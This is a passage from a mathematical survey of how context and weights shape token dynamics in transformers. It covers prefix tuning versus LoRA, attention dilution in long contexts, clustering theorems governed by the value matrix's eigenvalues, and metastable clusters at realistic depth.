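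These comparisons used one sentence from each of two datasets, so they show that the pattern can change, but not how much it usually does. In a broader measurement, Wang and colleagues compared the internal vectors at the 18th layer of adapted versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. With prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors, the similarity was 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the weights, it was 0.998. The researchers treat this similarity as a close stand-in for changes in attention, but it also reflects what the feed-forward networks did with the displaced tokens, so it is indirect evidence of altered attention patterns.

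A context can change how the question's words attend to one another, but only after it has moved those words in an earlier layer. Petrov and colleagues are therefore right about a single layer, and Wang and colleagues are right about a stack of them.

Prefixes changed the model more than LoRA did but performed worse. With one training example per category, prefix-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat recognised 5.6% of emotions in a test with 28 categories, compared with 36.2% for LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention. A long prefix takes so much attention that the model loses the details of the input, while a short one has little effect on a long input. Each prefix vector, like each word in a prompt, also has to both attract attention through $K$ and supply the right direction through $V$.

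To fix this, Wang and colleagues moved the trained part out of the weighted average and added its result to the attention output. Accuracy on the emotions rose to 45.2%. This supports their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the new component, a trainable matrix, can also express more than a list of prefix vectors.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory to derive a related limit. It treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from its training data and updates them on the evidence in the context. On this account, the best prompt is the one that gives the network the best evidence about the target task. For some target tasks no prompt provides enough evidence, so the weights have to change. In the terms used earlier, context is good at selecting among tasks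 that training made available.

### Very long contexts

At a fixed sharpness $\beta$, every token's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* that this holds even for a token that matches better than all the others by a constant margin. With $\beta=9$ and a margin of 0.5, one relevant token gets as much attention as 90 irrelevant ones. That is about 8% of the attention among a thousand tokens and 0.09% among a hundred thousand.

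Yu and colleagues prove consequences of this for complete transformers, including the feed-forward networks. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the answer's average error per token. It may strongly affect the first few words, but the answer's own tokens soon outnumber the prompt's. The theorem concerns a fixed answer, so it doesn't rule out that a short instruction could change the opening words and, through them, the rest of the answer, as in the steering experiment by Finlayson and colleagues.

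At the other extreme, when the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, it dominates both. A prompt that makes the model give a certain answer to one question then makes it give that answer almost as readily to any other question with the same length and last token. The last token has to match because the residual connection keeps its vector in the sum. In at least some transformers, prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems. Both theorems apply to a fixed model as the lengths grow, so they don't give the length at which a particular model reaches either extreme.

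Several long-context models counter the dilution by raising the sharpness with the number of tokens $n$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, list Qwen and SWAN-GPT, which scale the attention scores by $\log n$, and YaRN, which uses $(\log n)^2$. To find the right rate, they study a layer in which $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the identity and every two tokens have the same inner product $\rho$. They set $\beta=\gamma\log n$, which turns each exponential into a power of $n$. A token's weight on itself is then $n^{\gamma}$, and the weight on all the others together is about $n\cdot n^{\gamma\rho}=n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. For large $n$ the larger exponent wins, and the two are equal at

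$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Below this threshold, almost all of a token's attention goes to the others, in nearly equal parts, so every token receives the same average. Above it, each token attends only to itself and ignores the rest. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. If $p$ is the share that a token keeps for itself, the similarity (inner product of the directions) between two tokens' outputs is, for large $n$,

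$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+p^2(1-\rho)} .$$

Setting $p$ to 0, ½ and 1 gives the three values in the theorem by Chen and colleagues: $1$ below the threshold, $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$ at it, and $\rho$ above it. For $\rho=0.5$ the threshold is $\gamma=2$. The next table compares these limits with the formulas' values for a thousand tokens.

| $\gamma$ | $\beta$ for 1,000 tokens | Attention to itself | Output similarity, 1,000 tokens | Output similarity in the limit |
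|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 15% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 17.3 | 85% | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The change is gradual at this length because, in the first and last rows, the ratio between the two weights grows only as the fourth root of $n$. Even with a million tokens, a token at $\gamma=1.5$ would put 3% of its attention weight on itself.

The residual connection reduces the collapse. If the layer adds the attention output to the token's old vector, and that vector has length one, the limits become 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. Below the threshold, the tokens still move closer together, but one layer no longer merges them. The effect of repeated layers is a separate question.

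Chen and colleagues also relax the assumption that all pairs of tokens are equally similar. If the similarities fall into two separate ranges, each token attends to a small group of its closest matches in a middle phase. In their simulations of a single layer, the transition was sharp in high dimensions and more gradual in low ones, where the similarities vary more.

Whether the threshold is logarithmic depends on the geometry. Other researchers found a threshold near $\sqrt{\log n}$ for random scores with a bell-shaped distribution. Bruno and colleagues place the context tokens at random on the sphere around a fixed query and find a threshold of order $n^{2/(d-1)}$, where $d-1$ is the number of dimensions in which the tokens actually vary near the query. With 10 such dimensions and a hundred thousand tokens, $n^{2/(d-1)}$ is 10. They attribute the different thresholds to different geometries,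 so a single law need not hold for every model.

High sharpness also has a different effect in the model by Bruno and colleagues. The query there isn't among the tokens it attends to, and above the threshold all the attention goes to the single nearest context token. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a token is always its own best match, so the context has no effect on it above the threshold. Trained query and key matrices can produce either outcome, since they need not make a token's query match its own key.

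This suggests that evidence in a prompt can act in three different ways, all inferred from one idealised layer. Below the threshold, its effect depends on how much of it there is. Many examples that agree can dominate the average, but a single instruction in a long document gets lost, as do the differences between one question and another. Chen and colleagues prove that the attention output in this case hardly responds to small changes in individual tokens, so rewording one piece of evidence should make little difference.

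Near the threshold, a few well-matched tokens keep a sizeable share of the attention however much irrelevant text surrounds them. A short, relevant passage has its best chance of competing with a long context here. Far above the threshold, the output depends almost entirely on the best-matching token. If that is the token being updated, the context has almost no effect in that layer and the weights' default behavior proceeds. If it is a context token, even a hundred weaker pieces of evidence against it add almost nothing. Heads in a real model differ in effective sharpness, so the same prompt could produce all three situations within a single layer.

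## Whether context or weights decide where tokens end up in deep models

In a single attention layer, context moves a token part of the way towards an average of value vectors. A deep model repeats this step many times, and the clustering theorems describe where the tokens end up as the number of layers grows to infinity. If every prompt leads to the same final positions, the weights alone determine them. Otherwise, context also affects them. Which case holds depends mainly on the value matrix $V$.

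### The global clustering theorem

The central result, as Rigollet states it, is for the equation on the sphere with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ all equal to the identity. In three or more dimensions and at any sharpness $\beta\ge0$, the distance between any two tokens shrinks to zero from almost every starting arrangement. The exceptional arrangements have zero total volume, so tokens placed at random have zero probability of starting in one.

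The proof uses the interaction energy, which never falls and is a very smooth function. A classical theorem therefore guarantees that the tokens settle into an equilibrium. There are many equilibria; for example, two tokens at exactly opposite poles do not move. The remaining step is to show that every equilibrium except the single cluster is a saddle, a point from which the energy rises in at least one direction.

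To find such a direction, push all the tokens the same way along a random vector $w$. Let $s_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ be the similarity of two tokens. At an equilibrium the energy has no slope, so only its curvature matters. Averaged over all choices of $w$, the curvature is

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(1-s_{ij})\,e^{\beta s_{ij}}\Big[d-2-s_{ij}+\beta\,(1-s_{ij}^2)\Big].$$

Similarities never exceed one, so for $d\ge3$ no term is negative, and every pair that has not merged adds a positive amount. Some common push therefore raises the energy, and even a slight disturbance moves the tokens away from the equilibrium. The starting positions that lead exactly to a saddle form sets of lower dimension, like lines on a surface, and so have no volume.

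On a circle, where $d=2$, the bracket can be negative for similar tokens, so this argument fails. Rigollet reports that a recent proof covers the circle too.

The theorem establishes that the tokens merge, but not where or how soon. At high sharpness, merging can take far more layers than any real model has.

### The identity matrix leaves the place to the input

When all three matrices are the identity, the weights single out no direction. Rotating every starting vector in the same way rotates the whole motion, including the final cluster, so the input must determine where the cluster forms. If the tokens start in one half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast. The cluster then lies within the cone spanned by their starting vectors, because each token only moves towards a positive mixture of the others.

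Karagodin and colleagues prove that with causal masking and $V$ equal to the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position, for any $Q$ and $K$ and almost every initial arrangement of tokens. The first token attends only to itself, and the projection removes any pull along its own direction, so it never moves. The second token moves toward the first until it arrives there, and the others follow in turn. $Q$ and $K$ affect the tokens' paths and speeds but not where they end up.

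This result gives the prompt less influence than it seems to. Llama models, like many others, start every text with the same marker token, whose initial vector is learned in training. If such a model followed this equation to the limit, all its tokens would end at that vector whatever the user wrote. The input would determine the endpoint only in the formal sense that the marker is part of the input.

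The single cluster also depends on normalisation. The earlier model by Geshkovski and colleagues has no normalisation, and when $V$ is the identity, its rescaled tokens almost always converge to the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The tokens of a prompt can therefore form several clusters.

### A single strongest direction leaves only a sign

Trained value matrices are not the identity. An eigenvector of $V$ is a direction that $V$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Suppose the eigenvalues are real and the largest, $\lambda_1$, is positive and belongs to a single axis. $V$ stretches both directions along that axis, $\xi$ and $-\xi$, by $\lambda_1$. The spectral gap, $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, is the difference between the largest eigenvalue and the next.

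A single token shows what this gap does. It attends fully to itself, so its velocity is the part of $Vx$ that lies along the sphere. Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, solve this motion exactly, for a cluster of identical tokens, which moves just as one token would. In two dimensions, if $\theta$ is the angle between the token and $\xi$, their solution becomes

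$$\tan\theta(t)=e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,t}\,\tan\theta(0).$$

Suppose a token starts 80° from the top direction and $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. At depth 3, the exponential factor $e^{-3}\approx0.05$ reduces the tangent of the angle from 5.67 to 0.28, so the token is about 16° away. With $V=\mathrm{diag}(1.1,1)$, the factor at the same depth is $e^{-0.3}\approx0.74$, and the token is still about 77° away. The formula depends only on the product of the gap and the depth, so a gap one tenth as large needs ten times the depth to have the same effect.

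| Gap × depth | Token starting at 60° | Token starting at 80° | Token starting at 100° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52° | 77° | 103° |
| 1 | 33° | 64° | 116° |
| 3 | 5° | 16° | 164° |
| 6 | 0.2° | 0.8° | 179.2° |

Two tokens that start at 60° and 80° become almost indistinguishable, so any later computation with limited precision loses the difference between them. Tokens that start at 80° and 100° are just as close at first, but they lie on different sides of the border at 90° and end at opposite poles. When the product of gap and depth is large, a token's final position therefore depends almost entirely on which side of the border it started on, and small initial differences near the border grow much larger.

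In high dimensions, tokens normally start in the border region. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically lies about 89° from any given direction. If all the other eigenvalues are equal, the product of gap and depth must reach 4.2 before a token starting at that angle comes within 45° of $\xi$ or $-\xi$.

Depth in this formula also differs from the number of layers, because a real layer takes one finite step, adding $Vx$ to $x$ and then normalising. With $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, each step divides the tangent of the token's angle by $3/2$, so three layers bring the token from 80° to 59°, while the formula gives 16° at depth 3. The smooth equation is not accurate for steps this large.

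Karagodin and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for many tokens with causal masking. If $V$ has distinct positive eigenvalues, each token should end at $\xi$ or $-\xi$ for any $Q$ and $K$ and almost every starting position. If so, training would fix both possible destinations and the context could only choose between them, which is what we called selection earlier.

This limit can't literally describe a working language model. If the last token's final vector could only be $r\xi$ or $-r\xi$ for some fixed length $r$, the model would have only two possible sets of next-word probabilities, whatever the prompt. The log-odds between any two words would be a fixed number or its negative. But Bigelow and colleagues found that log-odds shifted gradually as they added examples. Real models must therefore stop well short of the limit, or other parts of the network must prevent them from reaching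 it.

### How earlier tokens choose the sign

A token's own starting side is not the only influence on its sign. The equations of Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, describe a new token when $N_+$ earlier tokens have already reached $\xi$ and $N_-$ have reached $-\xi$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the new token's angle to $\xi$. In two dimensions, with $Q^\top K$ equal to the identity, the equations reduce to

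$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{1-c^2}{Z}\Big[e^{\beta}(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,c+\lambda_1\big(N_+e^{\beta c}-N_-e^{-\beta c}\big)\Big],$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the attention weights before division. The first term in the bracket is the token's pull on itself, which drives it to the nearer pole. The second term is the pull of the context. Without context the border between the two outcomes is at 90°. Each earlier token at $\xi$ pushes that border towards $-\xi$, so that more starting positions lead to $\xi$.

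With $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $\beta=1$, one earlier token at $\xi$ moves the border to 118°, two move it to 136° and three to 154°. With four, the border disappears, and the new token goes to $\xi$ from every starting point except $-\xi$. Opposing tokens largely cancel out. Six at $\xi$ and two at $-\xi$ put the border at about 117°, close to the 118° for a single token at $\xi$.

When all the earlier tokens are at $\xi$, the number they need to capture every start is

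$$N_+>\frac{e^{2\beta}(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}{\lambda_1}.$$

The left side is the amount of agreeing context. The right side measures how strongly a token near $-\xi$ tends to stay there, which depends on the gap and grows exponentially with the sharpness. At $\beta=3$ the context needs 202 tokens instead of four. With $V=\mathrm{diag}(1.1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, a single token is enough, much as with the identity matrix, where every token follows the first.

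Even when the weights fix the two destinations, the context can change the size of their basins or remove one altogether. A token whose own starting position would take it to $-\xi$ can end at $\xi$ because enough earlier tokens are there. This is the closest the clustering models come to an override, but it assumes that the earlier tokens have already arrived, whereas in a real model all the tokens move at once.

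Without causal masking, the outcome also depends on sharpness. Kuehn and Yoon study the case in which $Q^\top K = V$ and $V$ is symmetric. They prove that if $\lambda_1$ exceeds the absolute value of every other eigenvalue and all tokens start on the same side, the tokens all converge to $\xi$ or all converge to $-\xi$. Within that half of the sphere, the number and content of the tokens don't affect where they converge.

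The proof doesn't cover tokens that start on both sides, so the researchers simulated 80 tokens from the same 200 starting arrangements at three levels of sharpness, $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, most runs ended with all tokens together. At $\beta=1.5$, the tokens formed groups at opposite poles in most runs. Both outcomes were common at $\beta=1$.

Their stability analysis helps to explain this. For $\lambda_1=1$ and $\beta=1$, a split between the poles can be stable only if the larger group has less than 7.4 times as many tokens as the smaller. The other eigenvalues must also be below 0.76 for equal groups and below 0.58 for a three-to-one split. At $\beta=0.1$, the larger group may have at most 1.2 times as many tokens, so almost any majority can absorb the minority. With the identity matrix, all the eigenvalues are 1, which is above the limit at any $\beta$, so opposite groups are unstable,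 in agreement with the global clustering theorem.

### The partial proof of the two-cluster conjecture

Nguyen and colleagues prove part of the conjecture by Karagodin and colleagues. Their proof allows the weights to change with depth but requires strong conditions. $V$ must be symmetric with distinct eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors must be the same at every depth. $Q^\top K$ must not mix $\xi$ with other directions, and within those other directions it may only rotate vectors and scale them all equally. The weights must converge as depth increases, and the largest eigenvalue must stay positive in the limit.

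The proof takes the tokens one at a time. If all the earlier tokens converge to $\xi$ or $-\xi$, the next one repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one of these points, apart from exceptional paths. The formal theorem doesn't show that the token stays close, so it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It also assumes that the earlier tokens converge fully, which is more than it proves for the next one, so applying it to each token in turn requires a further argument.

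Another result in the paper needs no special form of $Q$ and $K$, but it requires the earlier tokens to converge fast enough. The new token's components along directions with smaller eigenvalues die out, leaving at most one besides the component along $\xi$. From almost every starting point, the token converges to one of a finite number of points. Any of these points other than $\pm\xi$ lies in the plane spanned by $\xi$ and one other eigenvector, at a position that depends on $N_+$ and $N_-$. So where the conjecture is still open, the weights restrict the token to a small set of possible destinations, but the context helps determine which points are in that set.

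The conjecture required positive eigenvalues, and Nguyen and colleagues state that it generally fails when the largest eigenvalue is not positive. Their counterexample has two tokens in two dimensions, with the first fixed at $\xi$. With $\beta=3$ and eigenvalues of $-1$ and $-1.5$, the first token repels the second, while the second token's pull on itself still drives it towards the nearer pole. Putting these numbers into their equation shows that the two forces balance 53° from $\xi$, and that the second token stops there if it starts within 81° of $\xi$. Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads with a negative largest eigenvalue in practice, in the ALBERT model.

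The researchers tested the two-cluster outcome in simulations that met their theory's conditions, with up to 128 dimensions and 200 layers. They also ran 64 tokens in two dimensions through 5,000 identical blocks with random weights and a form of attention that Llama 3 uses. In both tests, the tokens tended to gather at opposite points. Both tests used artificial networks, and the researchers say the theory's conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models.

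Some indirect evidence about trained models comes from fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3. Researchers trained the same number of weights in each case, and accuracy at writing database queries was 73.0% when they adapted only $V$, 70.4% for $Q$ and 70.0% for $K$. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the three results were within 0.2 points. The first comparison fits the idea that $V$ sets the attractors, but the second shows no advantage for $V$. $V$ would also matter without any attractors, because it determines what attention passes on.

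### Several equally strong directions

If two or more independent directions share the largest eigenvalue of $V$, then $V$ acts like a multiple of the identity on the space $L$ they span. A single token's component outside $L$ fades to zero, while its component in $L$ keeps its direction. For example, with $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,2,1)$, a token that starts at $(0.3,\,0.4,\,0.87)$ converges to $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. The third coordinate fades, and the first two keep their original ratio.

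Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that, when there are many tokens and causal masking, all of them converge to the first token's component in $L$, rescaled to length one. The weights would then confine the limit to $L$, and the input would affect where in $L$ it lies only through the first token. If that token is a fixed marker, the rest of the prompt would again have no effect on where the tokens converge. The general statement remains unproven because the equilibria now form continuous sets instead of isolated points, which the method used for the identity matrix can't handle.

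Exactly equal eigenvalues are unlikely in a trained matrix, but at a finite depth $T$, nearly equal ones have almost the same effect. A direction whose eigenvalue is less than about $1/T$ below the largest weakens little relative to the strongest direction, so differences between starting positions along it survive. The identity matrix, the single strongest direction and the shared top space therefore lie on one scale, set by how many eigenvalues are within about $1/T$ of the largest. A deeper model has fewer eigenvalues in that range.

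Other matrices don't fit on this scale. In *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026) replace the exponential in the attention formula with a simple product, which lets them analyse a wide range of weights in two dimensions. If $Q^\top K$ is the identity and $V$ is symmetric with a largest eigenvalue of at least zero, the tokens gather on one axis and stop, for a certain class of starting distributions. If $V$ instead rotates every vector by a right angle, the tokens neither cluster nor come to rest. With other combinations of matrices, they cluster but keep moving. Simulations showed similar behaviour in higher dimensions and with ordinary attention. Nothing in training makes $V$ symmetric, so a real layer could combine stretching with rotation, and the answer would then also depend on the model's depth.

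### Fine-tuning moves the destination itself

When one direction dominates and all tokens start on its side, no prompt can change where they end up, but a change to the weights can. Koubbi and colleagues study this in their work on forgetting for LoRA, which here adds a low-rank matrix to $V$. They assume that $Q^\top K$ equals $V$, that $V$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and that fine-tuning makes the same symmetric change in every layer.

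The update has three effects. It changes the stretching along the old destination $u_1$ by an amount $a$. It mixes $u_1$ with other directions, with strength $\|b\|$, and it changes the other directions among themselves by at most $\|E\|$. The result is stable if

$$\text{gap}+a>2\|b\|+\|E\|.$$

The left side is the old direction's remaining lead, and the right side is the disturbance. If the condition holds, the tokens still form one cluster, at a new direction $\tilde u_1$ whose distance from $u_1$ is at most a constant times $(2\|b\|+\|E\|)/(\text{gap}+a)$.

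Suppose the update only mixes the two directions of the earlier example, with a strength of 0.1. For $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ the condition holds, since 1 is greater than 0.2, and the destination turns by 5.7°. For $V=\mathrm{diag}(1.1,1)$ it fails, and the same update turns the destination by 32°. A small gap therefore makes a model easier to influence through both the prompt and the weights, because more of the prompt survives to a given depth and a weight change of a given size moves the attractor further. With a large gap, the prompt loses its influence on everything but the sign, while fine-tuning still moves the destination, though by less.

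Koubbi and colleagues find a size threshold for random updates that differ from layer to layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each contributes a hundredth of the motion. If every layer pushes in the same direction, the total is one full push. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is only about a tenth of that. Random updates vanish from the result when they are much smaller than the square root of the number of layers. At about that size, they spread the tokens around the old destination, mostly along directions with small gaps. The theorem doesn't apply to larger updates.

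To test this, the researchers added random matrices of different ranks to Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, and measured how well it still predicted ordinary text. The loss stayed low for small matrices and rose sharply once their overall size passed a threshold, which was the same for every rank. In real fine-tuning, both size and rank mattered. Learned updates also overlapped more with the strongest direction of the original value matrices than random ones would, and for ranks 8 and 32 this overlap grew during training. Random matrices are therefore a poor guide to real fine-tuning, because learned updates don't cancel in the same way.

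A further theorem, for the model without normalisation, gives a threshold in depth. It assumes that the original tokens cluster by some depth. After a sufficiently small change to $V$, the tokens stay near the old clusters for at least ten times that depth. Under further conditions on the new matrix and the clusters, they eventually leave, and the theorem bounds the depth at which the first one does. In the researchers' illustration, lowering one eigenvalue from 1 to 0.99 eventually changes the clusters. In the formula for a single token, the effect of a small gap also grows with depth. A gap of 0.01 barely changes the tangent at depth 3 but shrinks it by a factor of 20 at depth 300.

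Koubbi and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a fine-tuned Qwen model's internal vectors differed from the original's by more than 20%. During training, this moved from about layer 28, the last one, to about layer 16. The shift is consistent with the theorem, but differences that accumulate from layer to layer would produce the same pattern. The test doesn't show that tokens left one cluster for another, or that the spectral gap controlled when they did.

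### When every layer has its own weights

Nearly all of these theorems use one value matrix, or at least one set of eigenvectors, at every depth. The outcome can be very different when the matrix changes with depth. Suppose a token starts at 80° and passes through three units of depth with $V=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which bring it to 16°. Three more units with $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, which favours the other direction, multiply the tangent by the same factor by which the first three divided it, and the token returns to 80°. Each matrix has a large eigenvalue gap, but their average has none, so the two stretches together leave the starting position unchanged.

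The gaps of different layers therefore add up only if the layers favour the same directions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related problem in which the border between the two poles moves with depth. If the border moves back and forth quickly enough, a token near it stays between the poles.

In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi and colleagues conclude that the simpler models, whose layers are all identical, are a principled approximation to trained deep transformers. Their reason is that when the noise in their random-weight model is small, only an average pull remains, and it is the same at every depth. But their theorem assumes that the layers are independent, and the paper acknowledges that training makes them depend on one another.

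Their results also separate clustering from the pull towards a fixed eigenvector, which occur together when layers are identical. With weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average pull vanishes, but tokens can still cluster. When $\beta$ is near zero and the dimension is high, the average similarity $u$ of the tokens follows $\dot u=u(1-u)$, which takes it to one from any positive start. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, which randomises only the value matrices, finds that groups at opposite poles can also persist. Clustering in a real model would therefore not be enough to show that the weights hold a fixed destination. One would also have to check whether different prompts lead to the same place and whether the value matrices of successive layers favour the same directions.

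## Temporary clusters and switching points at realistic depth

Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so its tokens may stop well short of the final positions the theorems describe. The answer would then depend on how far the tokens get and which groups they form on the way.

### How far tokens get in a few dozen layers

Rigollet gives exact speeds for a simple case called the equiangular model. Every two tokens start with the same similarity $\rho$, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the identity. By symmetry all pairs stay equally similar, so one number describes the whole system:

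$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}$$

The left side is the speed at which the $n$ tokens become more alike. The factor $1-\rho$ reduces this speed to zero as they merge. The denominator is the sum of one token's attention weights, where $e^{\beta}$ is its weight on itself. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so $\rho=0$ is a natural starting point. The initial speed is then $2/(e^{\beta}+n-1)$, which is low when the sharpness $\beta$ or the number of tokens is large.

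Solving the equation gives the depth at which tokens that start at right angles reach a similarity of 0.5.

| Attention sharpness $\beta$ | 32 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 175 | 21 |

If one layer counts as one unit of depth, 32 tokens at $\beta=1$ are halfway to merging after two layers. At $\beta=9$ they would still be far apart after the 96 layers of GPT-3. Adding tokens slows the start of merging at low sharpness, because many random directions nearly cancel in the average. At high sharpness it speeds merging up, because a token's combined attention to a thousand others can be comparable to its attention to itself.

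Effective depth here means the total amount of motion across a trained model's layers, which can differ between two models with the same number of layers. Each layer's contribution depends on how large its update is compared with the vector it changes.

### Groups form early and merge late

In the equiangular model, all pairs of tokens are equally far apart, so the tokens can only form one cluster. In a real prompt, some tokens start close together and others far apart. Those that start close can merge into several metastable clusters, which last a very long time before merging with each other.

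Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that such states exist when the tokens start in well-separated groups. The reason lies in the attention weights. A token gives a weight of about $e^{\beta}$ to each member of its own group and at most $e^{\alpha\beta}$ to any other token, where $\alpha$ is the largest similarity between groups. The pull between groups is therefore weaker by a factor of about $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$. The theorem bounds the time $T_1$ by which the groups have tightened and the time $T_2$ until which they persist:

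$$T_1\le 2n\,e^{8\varepsilon\beta}+e\,n\lambda\,\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1},\qquad T_2\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the initial width of the groups, so every token has a similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$ to the centre of its group. The number $\lambda$ sets how tight the groups must become, and $\alpha$ allows for groups that grow to twice their initial width. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than about $1/\beta$, the first bound grows in proportion to $\beta$, while the second grows exponentially.

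For ten tokens in two groups at right angles, with $\beta=25$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the theorem guarantees tight groups by depth 360 that last until at least depth 4,200. Real models have fewer than 360 layers, but 360 is only an upper bound on the depth at which the groups become tight. In a simulation by Geshkovski and colleagues, five tokens on a circle at $\beta=4$ formed two groups that were tight by depth 9 and stayed in place until about depth 356. A model with a few dozen layers could therefore form tight groups and end long before they merge.

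The requirement of separated groups is stricter than necessary. Many random tokens on a circle almost never satisfy it, yet simulations still show them forming metastable groups. If the dimension is far larger than the number of tokens, each random token counts as its own group, and the tokens barely move for an exponentially long time.

The groups merge one pair at a time, starting with the closest. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, show that two groups with similarity $s$ approach each other on a time scale of $e^{\beta(1-s)}$. At $\beta=30$ this is about 400 for a similarity of 0.8 and 3.3 million for a similarity of 0.5, so the closest pair merges while the other groups barely move. The interaction energy follows a staircase pattern, staying level for a long time and jumping at each merger. Geshkovski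 and colleagues prove the full staircase only on a circle, for specially prepared starting positions and a modified motion that treats very close tokens as one. The proof by Bruno and colleagues covers any dimension but stops just before the first merger.

Bruno and colleagues also find that, before the groups form, there is a phase that takes a fixed amount of depth however large $\beta$ is. When $\beta$ is large, a token $x$ attends almost only to tokens near the direction $K^{\top}Qx$. If the tokens fill the sphere densely, some token always lies near that direction, so attention returns roughly $V$ applied to it, whatever else the context contains. The tokens then move almost independently towards the directions that $VK^{\top}Q$ stretches most.

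Context would have little influence during this phase if the tokens filled the sphere, but no prompt can fill a sphere in thousands of dimensions. The result therefore suggests how weights could dominate early layers, but doesn't show that they do. In the next phase, which takes a time of order $\beta$, the tokens gather where they were already densest if $V$ attracts them, and spread out if $V$ repels them. Context affects this phase because it determines where the tokens are densest. The proof for the first phase needs only mild assumptions about the weights, but nobody has joined the three phases into one proof.

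### How many groups form and which tokens start them

Two tokens separated by a small angle $\theta$ have a similarity of about $1-\theta^2/2$. Each token therefore gives the other about $e^{-\beta\theta^2/2}$ times the attention weight it gives a token at its own position. This factor is small once $\theta$ is well above $\beta^{-1/2}$, which *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the effective range of attention. A circle has room for about $\sqrt\beta$ such ranges, up to a constant factor, which suggests a similar number of groups.

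Rigollet describes two calculations that support this estimate. One tracks how small irregularities in an evenly spread cloud of tokens grow into clusters, and gives an estimate of order $\sqrt\beta$. The other counts the peaks in a smoothed density of tokens on a line and gives $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$. With infinitely many tokens, the groups may never merge, since Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium with more than one cluster for $\beta$ of 100 or more.

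With causal masking, the order of the tokens also matters. Karagodin and colleagues compare how groups form to a parking problem that Alfréd Rényi studied in 1958, in which cars park at random places along a street until no gap is large enough for another. A token is a Rényi centre if it is farther than a distance $\delta$ from all earlier Rényi centres, and a strong Rényi centre if it is farther than $\delta$ from every earlier token. Only earlier tokens can move a strong centre, and they are all too far away to move it much. Later tokens that start nearby drift towards it.

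The researchers simulated 200 tokens that started at random places on a circle, with $\beta=64$. They set $\delta$ to $4\beta^{-1/2}$, or about 29°, where the pull between two tokens is about 400 times weaker than at its peak. At most 12 centres fit on the circle at that spacing, and Rényi's result implies about nine on average. By depth 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which barely moved until at least depth 500.

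The researchers prove that strong centres stay nearly still for a time, which is shorter for centres later in the text. In this simulation, a centre is guaranteed to drift by no more than 2.4° while its position in the text multiplied by the depth stays below about 24. A centre at the second token would stay within this limit for at least about 12 units of depth, and one at the tenth for at least about 2.4. The clusters in the simulation lasted much longer than these lower bounds.

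The proof is incomplete at the step where the centres gather the other tokens. Karagodin and colleagues show that centres held artificially in place eventually attract all the other tokens, but they don't show how fast, so a centre that is free to move might move away first. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) also reports stable clusters in causal attention.

In a chat model, the start marker and the system prompt come before anything the user writes. If trained models behave like this one, those tokens would start the first groups and the user's words would tend to join them. A later instruction could start a new group only if it began far enough from all the existing centres.

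More dimensions leave room for many more groups, about $\beta^{(d-1)/2}$ in $d$ dimensions. Karagodin and colleagues expect the relevant number of dimensions to be much smaller than $d$, because a value matrix with a few dominant directions first draws the tokens into the space those directions span.

### How separation protects a group

*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, from August 2026, measures separation by the overlap gap $\Delta$. This is the similarity of tokens within a cluster, which is one, minus their similarity to the nearest other cluster. The model has as many dimensions as tokens, $N$, and tokens don't attend to themselves. The token vectors have length $\sqrt N$, so after the usual division by $\sqrt d$ a difference in similarity counts $\sqrt N$ times as much as on the unit sphere. For small clusters, the attention that leaks to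 other clusters is at most about

$$N e^{-\beta\sqrt N\,\Delta}.$$

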